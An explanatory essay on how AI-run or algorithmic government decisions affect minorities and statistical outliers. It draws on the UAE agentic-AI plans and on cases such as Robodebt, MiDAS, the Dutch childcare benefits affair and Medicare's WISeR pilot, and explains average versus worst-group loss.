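# How AI-run societies might treat minority groups and outliers, and why this is hard to predict

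## What would an AI-run society be, and who would be a minority or an outlier in it?

In an AI-run society, AI systems make, rather than only advise on, a large share of the decisions that bind its members, such as who owes tax, who gets a residence permit or a home carer, and whom the police stop. No such society exists, but governments already use software for parts of this work, and some have announced that they want AI to do far more of it. Two kinds of people who differ from the norm in such a society are easy to confuse. A minority group shares a trait, belief or way of life that most of the population does not, as a Sikh family in Norway does. An outlier is a person whose circumstances or behaviour are rare in the data a system learned from, whether or not that person belongs to a recognised group. For example, a Norwegian sailor who worked for twenty years under six different flags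 and now claims a pension is an outlier in the pension office's records, though he may belong to the majority in every other respect.

### Four degrees of AI rule

AI can take over public decisions by degrees.

1. AI advises an official. A system scores or summarises the case, and a person decides it.
2. AI decides single cases under fixed rules. Software renews a passport if the applicant meets certain conditions, and people wrote the conditions.
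3. AI agents exercise discretion. An agent is an AI system that carries out a chain of steps on its own. At this level it chooses which evidence to ask for, how to weigh it and whether someone deserves an exception.
4. AI sets the policy itself, for example who qualifies for a benefit, and revises it as results come in.

Most governments that use such systems are on the first two rungs. Even systems this low on the ladder can do serious harm. *Beware of Government by AI*, by Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, recounts how welfare agencies in the Netherlands, Australia and the United States did so with fairly simple algorithms. The rungs are also not always distinct. An official who has one minute per file and approves whatever the system recommends is on the first rung on paper but close to the second in practice.

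Despite its title, the first AI "minister", Albania's Diella, sits on the first rung at most. Diella began as a chatbot on the state's online services portal, and in September 2025 parliament confirmed a cabinet that included it. Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it a role in public procurement. A year later, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026), reporters from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network still could not establish what Diella did in public tenders. The head of the procurement agency told them that the project was "still in development" and that its staff had barely finished writing the technical specifications. No one had been named as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition had taken that question to the Constitutional Court. In a speech that appears in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit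 të Përqendruar*, Rama presented a new procurement system in which technology supports every step and people make the decisions.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan that appears to go further toward AI-run government than any other government has announced. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". He also said that the state would judge the performance of ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

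In May the Cabinet followed up the announcement by telling each ministry to form a team under its own minister, approving a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and ordering training for 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

Autonomous decisions across half of a government would be the third rung, but the systems officials have built so far look mostly like the first. They launched four agents in May. According to *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, the procurement agent supports procurement teams, the customer-service agent gives human staff quicker access to information, another helps technicians, and the tax agent improves data checking and speeds up audits. In November ministers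 demonstrated Mira, a "concierge" agent. From March 2027, it will take requests in everyday language and carry out transactions such as passport renewals itself. Some procedures may still need the user's approval or a government body's intervention, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026). That would put Mira somewhere around the second rung.

The wording has softened too. The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). A service in which a clerk consults an AI assistant could count as "supported". Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, had earlier called the target achievable if it means AI-assisted services.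 In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, he also said that questions of trust and accountability still hold back full autonomy in complex areas. WAM's account of the strategy doesn't give the share that has moved so far. Even if it did, AI could support half of all services without making half of all decisions, let alone half of those that matter most to the people concerned.

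Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, has described the limits the government plans to set on its use of AI. He said at a conference in Dubai in October that officials had mapped all services and found that about 70% could tolerate some AI, while the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%. On those numbers, the 50% target covers five of every seven services that could tolerate some AI. He also said that every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions for human and automated auditors, that the institution deploying an agent is responsible for any harm, and that decisions affecting a person's livelihood are a "red line". These details come from the minister's own description, as reported in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. The restriction on livelihood decisions may also change, since Khaleej Times' *'No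 $ sign on human life'* (2026) quotes him as saying that it applies "especially at this point", while nobody knows the technology's true capabilities.

How officials apply that line matters a lot for people with unusual lives. Officials sorted services by risk, but one person's livelihood can still depend on a service that is low-risk for nearly everyone else. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, who call the plan "reckless", imagine a migrant worker who loses his residency because an AI system cannot parse his employer's filings. The worker is hypothetical, though they argue that he fits a documented pattern, and they wrote in April, before Al Olama spoke of a red line. The services that officials have announced for Mira do include renewing residency permits for family members. Renewal is paperwork for most families, but someone will have to decide whether to classify it as paperwork or as a matter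 of livelihood.

The November targets include halving the time government operations take and improving the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90%. These targets measure overall performance, so a ministry could meet all of them while a few hundred residents fared worse than before.

No government has reached the fourth rung. The closest attempt is the strategy and governance strand of the same plan, which aims to make complex decisions ten times faster through "AI-powered strategies" that would be continuously analysed, tested and updated, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* reports that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs wants to move 75% of its own work to agentic AI and spend less time preparing policies and legislation. Huda Al Hashimi, the official in charge of the strategy strand, describes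 the division of labour as "Human leads, AI enables" in ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). This formally keeps policy in human hands, but whether humans keep control in practice probably depends on how much time they have to disagree.

### Objective, proxy and training data

To see how an AI system comes to treat one person differently from another, suppose a health ministry wants a system to hand out scarce places in physical rehabilitation.

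The system needs an objective, which is the quantity its engineers build or train it to maximize or minimize. The ministry wants healthier people, but no database records health as a single number, so the engineers pick a proxy, a measurable stand-in for health. They choose the number of days until a patient is back in paid work, because payroll records contain it for nearly everyone with a job. The system's objective is then to save as many of those days as possible.

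The system learns from past cases, called training data. Here these might be the files of 200,000 former patients, with each one's age, diagnosis, date of return to work, and whether they got a place. The system starts with arbitrary internal numbers and uses them to predict each former patient's return date. A training program compares the prediction with the real date, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A rule such as "prefer office workers with back pain" may emerge as a pattern in the numbers without anyone writing it down, and the engineers may be unable to state it. The system then estimates how many days of absence a place would prevent for each new patient, and it gives places to the patients with the highest estimates.

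The objective is harder to find in agents that run on large language models (systems trained on vast amounts of text), because no single line of code contains it. People wrote most of that text for other purposes, and an agent's behaviour in a given office depends both on what its developer trained it to do and on the agency's instructions.

### Three ways of not fitting

Three people apply to the imaginary rehabilitation scheme, and each of them fails to fit in a different way.

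The first is a rich woman, the owner of a shipping company, who has a muscle disease that a few hundred people in the country share. She is rare in the data. Only three of the 200,000 files resemble hers, too few to separate the effect of therapy from luck, so the system's estimate relies on patients with more common conditions and may be far too high or too low. She would not score badly on the objective if anyone could measure her case properly, because the right therapy would have her back at work in a month. She also agrees with the ministry's goal of getting people back to work. Her rarity does not leave her powerless, since she can pay for a private clinic.

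The second applicant, a retired bus driver with a broken hip, is a very typical patient, and thousands of files look like his. The system correctly predicts that he will do no paid work with or without therapy, so it puts him last and he gets no therapy. A more accurate system would put him last with more confidence, because he scores badly on the objective itself. If the ministry wants health, paid work was a bad proxy for people his age, and the ministry should want to correct that mistake. If it really wants workers, the system is functioning as intended and his disagreement is with the government.

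A forty-year-old office worker with a bad back gets a place in rehabilitation within the week, because the data include many people like her and therapy would save many days of absence. She believes that the state should not rank sick people by their use to employers, and publishing that opinion is a crime in her country. The rehabilitation system serves her well, even though she disagrees with the values behind it. Her trouble begins when another system, which scans what citizens write, flags her posts.

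Their remedies differ as well. Better data on uncommon diseases would help the shipowner but not the bus driver, whose case the system already predicts well. Better data on the office worker, such as her messages and her friends, would mainly help the police. If the ministry replaced paid work with a broader measure of recovery, the bus driver would move up the list, but the estimate for the shipowner would be no more reliable. So the common proposal to make training data more inclusive is sensible but addresses only one of the three complaints. Some people will have all three. A member of a small farming sect might have a very rare inherited disorder, work without wages, and reject the state's idea of a useful life.

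### The average man and the scattered edge

People were measured by their distance from the average long before AI. Astronomers averaged repeated measurements of a star's position, since the star has one true position and the differences between measurements are errors. In the nineteenth century, the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet applied this method to people. He treated the "average man" as the equivalent of the star's true position, and real individuals as deviations from him. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian researcher in inclusive design, quotes him in University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average* as saying that a person with all the average man's qualities would represent "all that is great, good, or beautiful", and that departures from his proportions would amount to "deformity and disease".

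The analogy fails because the astronomer's measurements are all of one star, while a population's are of many different people. A system that minimises prediction error also doesn't depend on Quetelet's ideas about beauty, but his norm can return through the way people use such systems. One of Treviranus's examples is exam-monitoring software that flags unusual behaviour as suspicious, so a student who looks away from the screen because of a disability is treated as having done something wrong.

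For several decades, Treviranus has asked people she meets what they need in order "to thrive and participate fully", and she plots their answers in a space of many dimensions. She calls the resulting picture of human variety the "human starburst". In it, 80% of the points fall in the central 20% of the space, and the other 20% are scattered across the remaining 80%, which makes the centre sixteen times as dense as the edge. She is describing her own data, and the article gives no sample size or method for measuring the distance between two needs. Because she also did not draw a random sample and the numbers are very round, the starburst is better taken as an illustration than as a measurement.

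Still, it shows that the points at the edge are far from one another as well as from the centre, which the word "minority" obscures. A blind student and a night-shift worker who looks after a parent with dementia both need things that standard services do not provide, but they need different things. Treviranus says that such people are numerous when taken together. They may outnumber a religious or linguistic minority but have nothing to organise around, while members of that minority can found a newspaper or a party around what they share.

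### Why protected groups and outliers overlap only partly

Anti-discrimination laws usually work from a list of traits, commonly including sex, race, religion, disability and age. The list covers many people who are not outliers, such as women, who are half of the population and not rare in most public records. It also omits many outliers, such as sailors with six flags in their employment history. Among the applicants for rehabilitation, the bus driver might have a claim for age discrimination, depending on the country. The shipowner's disease may count as a disability, which would group her with people whose needs are nothing like hers. Some countries would protect the office worker's opinion, but it is a crime in her own.

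The group with the fullest legal rights can also be a numerical minority, as citizens are in the UAE, where foreign residents far outnumber them. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that bias is a particular concern in such a multilingual and multicultural population, and called for AI models to be audited continuously as well as tested before release.

An audit's findings depend on how the auditor groups people. The usual method compares error rates between groups, and each group must be large enough to tell a real difference from chance. This can expose a system that treats dual nationals worse than other citizens, if the records include thousands of dual nationals. But an audit can also find acceptable results for disabled applicants as a whole when the system refuses everyone with one uncommon condition. Treviranus complains that the bodies that certify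 AI as ethical themselves rely on statistics, and so dismiss harm to outliers as insignificant or "merely anecdotal". She cites no particular audit, but the difficulty is real. If the pension office wrongly refuses the sailor, the auditor has one case and nothing to compare it with.

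## What has happened where algorithms already decide about citizens?

Governments have let software decide about citizens for more than a decade, and judges, auditors and inquiries have examined some of the results in detail. Of six of the best-documented systems, four are no longer in use (Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS, the Dutch childcare benefits model and Arkansas's home-care algorithm). The other two, South Africa's online grant and a pilot in Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, are still running. Most of the six would not count as AI in today's sense, including Robodebt, probably the most notorious, whose core calculation was simple division.

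### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office records income by the year. From 2015, at first as a pilot, the welfare department compared the two sets of figures with a computer system that used no machine learning. When they didn't match, the department wrote to the person to ask why, sometimes about a job from five years earlier. If the person did not answer, or could not find the old payslips, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the year (or over whatever period the employer had declared), recalculated the benefit and issued a debt.

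A simplified benefit with invented rates shows whom this hurts. Someone with no earnings gets $600 a fortnight. The first $150 earned each fortnight doesn't affect the benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. A fruit picker and a clerk both earn $26,000 in a year of 26 fortnights, and both report every dollar correctly. The picker earns it all in eight fortnights and claims the benefit for the other 18. The clerk works part-time and claims all year.

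| | Fruit picker | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $3,250 in each of 8 fortnights, then nothing | $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights |
| Benefit correctly paid | 18 × $600 = $10,800 | 26 × $175 = $4,550 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 a fortnight | $1,000 a fortnight |
| Benefit the system allows | 18 × $175 = $3,150 | 26 × $175 = $4,550 |
| Debt | $7,650 | $0 |

The picker actually owes nothing. Under these rates the benefit reaches zero once someone earns $1,350 in a fortnight. During the season she earns $1,900 more than that, which doesn't reduce her benefit any further because it is already zero. Averaging treats this extra money as if she had earned it in the fortnights when she didn't work, which lowers the benefit calculated for those fortnights.

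Small variations in income don't cause this error. If the clerk earned $800 one fortnight and $1,200 the next, his benefit would be $275 and then $75, the same total as two payments of $175. So an official who tested the method on people with steady or slightly varying hours would have found nothing wrong. The false debts went to people who earned much of their money in short periods, such as students with summer jobs and casual workers between contracts.

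The Federal Court later said the department had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. The scheme ended after one of those people, Deanna Amato, sued. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on income averages alone and, days later, conceded in court that her debt had no lawful basis. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and that government lawyers had warned about income averaging in 2014, before the scheme started.

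### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and added an accusation of fraud. Employers report wages by the quarter, but benefits depend on weekly earnings. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the agency switched on in October 2013, could spread a quarter's wages over all its weeks, so someone who lost a job in February and claimed benefits in March appeared to have been earning in March. The system then put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account, which many people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as grounds for a finding of fraud. The state charged a penalty of four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

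MiDAS followed rules that people had written. In just under two years it made 40,195 fraud findings with no human involvement, and the agency's later review found 85% of them wrong. Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped the fully automatic findings that summer. In a 2017 settlement, it agreed to complete the review and repay people. The state's supreme court did not rule that claimants could seek damages until 2022, and by then some had gone bankrupt.

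### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority's model is the only one of the six that certainly used machine learning. From 2013 it scored applications for childcare benefit by how closely they resembled past applications that officials had found to be wrong, and an official checked the highest scorers. One of the indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. O'Sullivan (2026) recounts in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the government presented the model as a way to replace caseworkers' discretion with objective scores.

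O'Sullivan writes that the design penalised dual nationality and low income. The Dutch data protection authority's 2020 finding differed slightly on nationality. It found that the model used whether a person had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Separately, the tax authority had kept the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens on file without needing them, and had used nationality in its searches for organised fraud.

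A high score put families under suspicion, but the tax authority's reading of the law ruined them. Under that reading, a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could oblige parents to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Some accusations also began without the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of more than 200 families because they all used the same childminding agency. A different algorithm would therefore have spared some families the suspicion, but any family still suspected would have faced the same demand for repayment.

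The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. It dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018, after using it for five years, while a few lawyers, journalists and members of parliament were pressing it for answers. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, "Unprecedented Injustice", in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

### Home care by category in Arkansas

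Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people wash, eat and get out of bed at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to set the hours of care. After that, the nurse still visited but no longer set the hours. She filled in a long questionnaire, and software used the answers to sort the person into one of 23 categories, each with a fixed number of hours. Researchers had derived the categories from data on how much care people use, but the software applied fixed rules and did not learn from data.

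Several thousand people depended on the programme. By the state's figures, a little under half of them lost hours and a slightly smaller share gained some, as one would expect if nurses had been inconsistent and the software was evening out their decisions. But some of the losses were very large. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with nearly every movement, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

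Officials could not tell people why their hours had changed. Legal Aid of Arkansas learned the reason for some of the cuts only when it sued the state and its lawyers questioned the system's designers. The software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, and the error had mostly lowered people's hours. In 2018 a state judge struck the system down on a different ground, that the state had adopted it without proper public notice. The state replaced it with another assessment the following year.

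### South Africa's online-only grant

A South African court has also ruled against its government's system, but the system is still running. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with almost no income. The state launched it in 2020 and made applications online-only in April 2022, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Software checks each applicant against bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases the regulations treated the result as final. Although the article's title refers to AI, Gaffley describes software that matches records, with no sign of a model that learns. One test was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit, so a loan or money held for somebody else could count as income.

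Gaffley puts the number of recipients at 16 million at the start and 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated that 18.3 million people needed the grant. These totals do not separate people whom the checks wrongly refused from people who could not apply online or no longer qualified. The two organisations that sued, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, say that about 14% of eligible people lack internet access and that 10 to 15% of approved people go without payment each month, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). In court they put wrongful exclusion by the databases at 33% and the rejection rate for appeals at 99%, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. These figures come from one side of the case, but if both are roughly right, the appeals are close to useless, because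 a process that caught the databases' errors would reverse far more than 1% of refusals.

In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. He ordered the government to accept applications in person, and to raise the grant and the income threshold over time. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) quotes his findings that the online application had an "ulterior purpose" of reducing uptake and that the agencies had stayed within budget through "procedural barriers". Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, told the newspaper that officials added the barriers after the Treasury had fixed the budget, and that nobody had based the budget on the number of people in need.

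The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online, according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. The present grants, roughly eight million at R370 a month, come to about R36 billion a year. The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November, Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The government has extended the grant to March 2028, and the permanent policy meant to replace it is waiting for the ruling.

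### Medicare's WISeR pilot

WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, is probably the closest of the six to present-day AI. Since 1 January 2026, doctors who treat patients under traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have had to either get a private company's approval before certain treatments or have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. These treatments include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Medicare had reason to be suspicious of some of them. *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, in Financial Express, cites figures from the health-policy organisation KFF showing that average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

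The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, invited the companies to use AI and machine learning but requires a licensed clinician to make every refusal, so the AI officially only advises. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much the clinicians rely on it or how long they spend on each case.

How CMS pays the companies is better documented. Ordinary Medicare contractors recover the cost of their reviews, while WISeR's companies receive a share of the spending their reviews prevent, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit office. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also reduces the pay of companies with low quality scores, but only by 5 to 10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency. According to *New More Perfect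 Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, CMS's own actuary had warned of an incentive "to deny as many claims as possible".

The records cover roughly the first three months. In that time two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. Companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. In Ohio, Innovaccer's software was so far from ready that the contractor told CMS it would approve every request automatically until the software was finished.

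CMS noticed many of these problems itself. In letters to four of the companies, it cited 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in New Jersey and "denial patterns that raise questions" in Washington (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). The New Jersey and Arizona contractors largely blamed a rushed start. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish whether anyone lost care they needed, but patients did wait. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

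The only measurement so far of the effect on care comes from health researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the change in the six states after the launch with the change in the rest of the country. Over the first six months, back injections fell by 15.0% and the other listed services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Services that do not yet need approval showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, so the approval requirement probably caused the drop.

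Neprash says they cannot tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Injections were down by about 21% in the first quarter but only about 9% in the second, while the other services barely recovered, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*. If the requirement had simply removed wasteful injections, the number would probably have stayed down. The partial recovery is weak evidence that injections were delayed, or that doctors learned what to write on the form, but two quarters are too few to tell.

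These figures don't show who the refused patients were. The reviewer compares each request with standard coverage criteria, so a patient with an unusual history might well fare worse than a typical one, but no published breakdown tests this. As late as June, CMS had released no comprehensive data, according to a letter from the Office of Representative DelBene (2026).

WISeR may end for reasons unrelated to its results. GAO concluded in May that the health department should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The stopgap law that funds the programme expires on 11 December, but CMS plans to add more services.

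### Intent, carelessness and errors nobody noticed

The Dutch case comes closest to the deliberate targeting of a minority group, because officials chose to treat foreign nationality as a sign of risk and used it in manual investigations too. They were looking for fraud and thought that nationality would help them find it. Twala also found intent in South Africa, if his finding survives the appeal, but the aim he described was to save money. The scheme shut out the people who found an online form hardest to complete. Officials could run such a scheme with no hostility to anyone and balance its errors across every protected group. O'Sullivan similarly argues that a system can pass an audit's tests of statistical fairness and still be predatory if the policy behind it is punitive.

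Robodebt and MiDAS both look careless at first, but that word is too mild for Robodebt. Although dividing a year's pay by 26 required no dislike of fruit pickers, Australian officials had legal advice against averaging before they began and years of complaints afterwards, and the debts brought in money. WISeR's pay formula is a deliberate choice with a foreseeable risk, but nobody has yet shown how much it affects decisions.

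The cerebral palsy error in Arkansas is the clearest case of a mistake that nobody noticed. It affected people with one condition in one programme, and nobody looking at the totals had reason to suspect it, since nearly as many people gained hours of care as lost them. Even the affected patients could see only that their own hours had fallen. People have found other errors of this kind through luck or persistence, as when researchers gained access to the data behind a health-cost algorithm that underrated the needs of Black patients. Errors that mostly affect people with rare traits probably last longest, because fewer people are in a position to spot the pattern.

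### How far six cases can be trusted

These cases are well documented because many people complained and lawyers or journalists took an interest. Software that renews licences without incident doesn't prompt a public inquiry, so the cases are not a random sample and can't show how often automated decisions go wrong. They do support Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's argument that welfare algorithms have done serious harm, since a few cases are enough to establish that it can happen, but they would not support an argument that such harm is typical.

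The selection also works in the other direction, because the famous cases probably give too much weight to errors that many people share and too little to errors that fall on outliers. Robodebt made the same mistake about hundreds of thousands of people, so lawyers could bring a class action. The sailor who served under six flags has no class to join. If the pension office refuses him and ten thousand other people, each for a different reason, the total harm might rival MiDAS's without causing a scandal.

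Official disclosure fills only some of this gap. Canada publishes an impact assessment of the software that sorts visitor-visa applications by risk. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares this assessment with what applicants write on Reddit. The assessment lists safeguards and limited effects, while the applicants share guesses about why they were refused and describe how months of waiting affect their plans. People who post about visas on Reddit are a self-selected group, and their guesses about the software may be wrong. But they do face long waits, and the paper finds that the official assessment does not adequately capture this.

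Michigan offers a rare comparison between automated decisions and those involving human officials. The review that found 85% of the fully automatic fraud findings wrong also covered 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. That is a terrible error rate for fraud accusations, though about half the rate for the fully automatic findings. The comparison isn't clean, because the staff worked with the same system and may have received different kinds of cases.

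Evidence from Medicare is no easier to use. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* gives improper payments as 7.3% of traditional Medicare's spending in 2026, but that figure counts payments that broke the rules, often for lack of documents, and leaves out wrongful refusals. DelBene's office cites a federal inspector's finding that private Medicare plans lost 75% of appeals against their refusals. People tend to appeal when they have a good case, so the error rate among all refusals is presumably lower. To learn whether software or caseworkers treat unusual people worse, someone would have to give both the same files and establish the right answers independently, which is roughly what Amsterdam attempted in a welfare pilot. Nobody did this before Robodebt or MiDAS was introduced. According to the Congressional Research Service, CMS chose WISeR's six states so that evaluators could compare each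 with similar states. So far, though, researchers have used the comparison to count procedures, which doesn't show which patients needed them.

All six systems also operated in countries where a claimant could sue the state and a newspaper could print the result. Even there, stopping them was slow. MiDAS's automatic findings continued for almost two years, Arkansas's algorithm for more than two, Robodebt for over four and the Dutch nationality indicator for five. Sometimes the ruling depended on a procedural mistake. A judge struck down Arkansas's algorithm because the state had not published its notice properly. Where courts do not review such systems, much less is known about them. Most of what outsiders know about the policing platform in Xinjiang comes from leaked files and from a police app that researchers reverse-engineered.

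## Why does a system that is right on average fail people who are rare?

Officials could have avoided much of the harm in those six cases. But even well-meaning officials with accurate records would face a problem, because the standard way of training a predictive system gives very little weight to mistakes about a small group.

### Fifty claimants in a thousand

Engineers usually train a system to make its average loss as small as possible. Loss is a number for how bad a mistake is. If a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the average loss is simply the share of decisions that are wrong. It can also be written group by group:

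average loss = (share of group 1 × error rate in group 1) + (share of group 2 × error rate in group 2) + …

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claimants, 950 from the majority and 50 from a minority, and two models to choose from.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, majority | 38 of 950 (4%) | 57 of 950 (6%) |
| Wrong decisions, minority | 20 of 50 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Wrong decisions, total | 58 | 62 |
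| Average loss | 0.058 | 0.062 |

Training on the average leads to model A, which gets two in five minority claimants wrong, even if nobody dislikes them. The average gives the majority's error rate a weight of 0.95 and the minority's a weight of 0.05, so an improvement of one percentage point for the majority offsets a 19-point deterioration for the minority. If the minority had 63 members instead of 50, with the majority correspondingly smaller, model B would have the lower average loss, and the same people with the same needs would face one error in ten.

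Under the worst-group rule, the office compares the models by their error rates in the group each serves worst. Those rates are 40% for A and 10% for B, so it picks B. B makes 19 more wrong decisions about the majority than A would and 15 fewer about the minority, which is four more mistakes in total. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) likens this rule to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours whatever makes the worst-off group as well off as possible.

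Four extra mistakes in a thousand may seem few, but the worst-group rule can lead to many more. Imagine a model C that errs on 8% of each group. It makes one fewer mistake than B on minority claimants but 19 more on majority claimants. C is still the better model under the rule, because its highest group error rate is 8% and B's is 10%. In the 1970s, critics of Rawls made much the same complaint about his principle, calling it extremely averse to risk.

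As a compromise, the office could count each minority error as more than one majority error. B beats A once a minority error counts for about 1.3 majority errors, and C beats B only if it counts for more than 19. So people who disagree widely about how much extra weight a minority deserves could still agree on B.

### Where the trade-off comes from

Ideally the office would have a model that is wrong about 4% of the majority and 10% of the minority. Engineers can sometimes build one, depending on why the errors occur.

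Suppose a system has to set the number of physiotherapy sessions for 1,000 patients. The 950 majority patients need 10 each and the 50 minority patients need 20, but nothing in the files distinguishes them, so everyone must get the same number. If the engineers minimise the average squared error, everyone gets 10.5 sessions. If they minimise the average absolute error, everyone gets exactly 10, the same as if there were no minority patients. The worst-group rule, which minimises the error for whichever group fares worse, gives 15, which is five too few for the minority and five too many for the majority. If the files recorded which group each patient belonged to, the system could prescribe 10 sessions to the majority and 20 to the minority, with no trade-off between them.

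In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) call people for whom a rule learned from data does not work exceptions, and they give four causes. One is a missing fact, as with the physiotherapy patients. The data may also contain too few similar people, as with the shipowner and her rare muscle disease. The model may be too simple to represent the pattern, though this is probably less of a problem in today's very large models. Or engineers may have trained it on a different population, for example on American criminal cases for use in Britain. The remedies differ, and the office cannot tell from an error rate of 40% which one it needs. Collecting ten times as many files would not help the physiotherapy patients if the new files lacked the same line.

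### Medical spending as a proxy for illness

All this assumes that the records measure what the system is meant to predict. The health-cost algorithm mentioned earlier shows what can happen when they measure something slightly different, in that case the cost of care instead of the need for it.

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier appointments. Places are scarce, so software scores the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The study also used the insurance claims that the product took as input and the patients' later medical records. Patients in the top 3% automatically qualified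 for consideration, and doctors reviewed others who scored above the 55th percentile.

The software did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have $5,147 in medical costs and White patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions on average than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8).

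The two results are compatible because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, by $1,801 a year for the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues mention possible reasons, including obstacles such as transport and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way some doctors treat Black patients. Because of this gap, an accurate forecast of spending had to underestimate how ill Black patients were, and a more accurate forecast would not have helped.

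To gauge the size of the gap, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers separately tested the effect of giving the algorithm a better target by training new models on the hospital's own data, and found a smaller change. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. People sometimes mistakenly cite the simulation's figures as the effect of changing the target. The chronic-conditions model was less useful for predicting spending, since the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the cost model.

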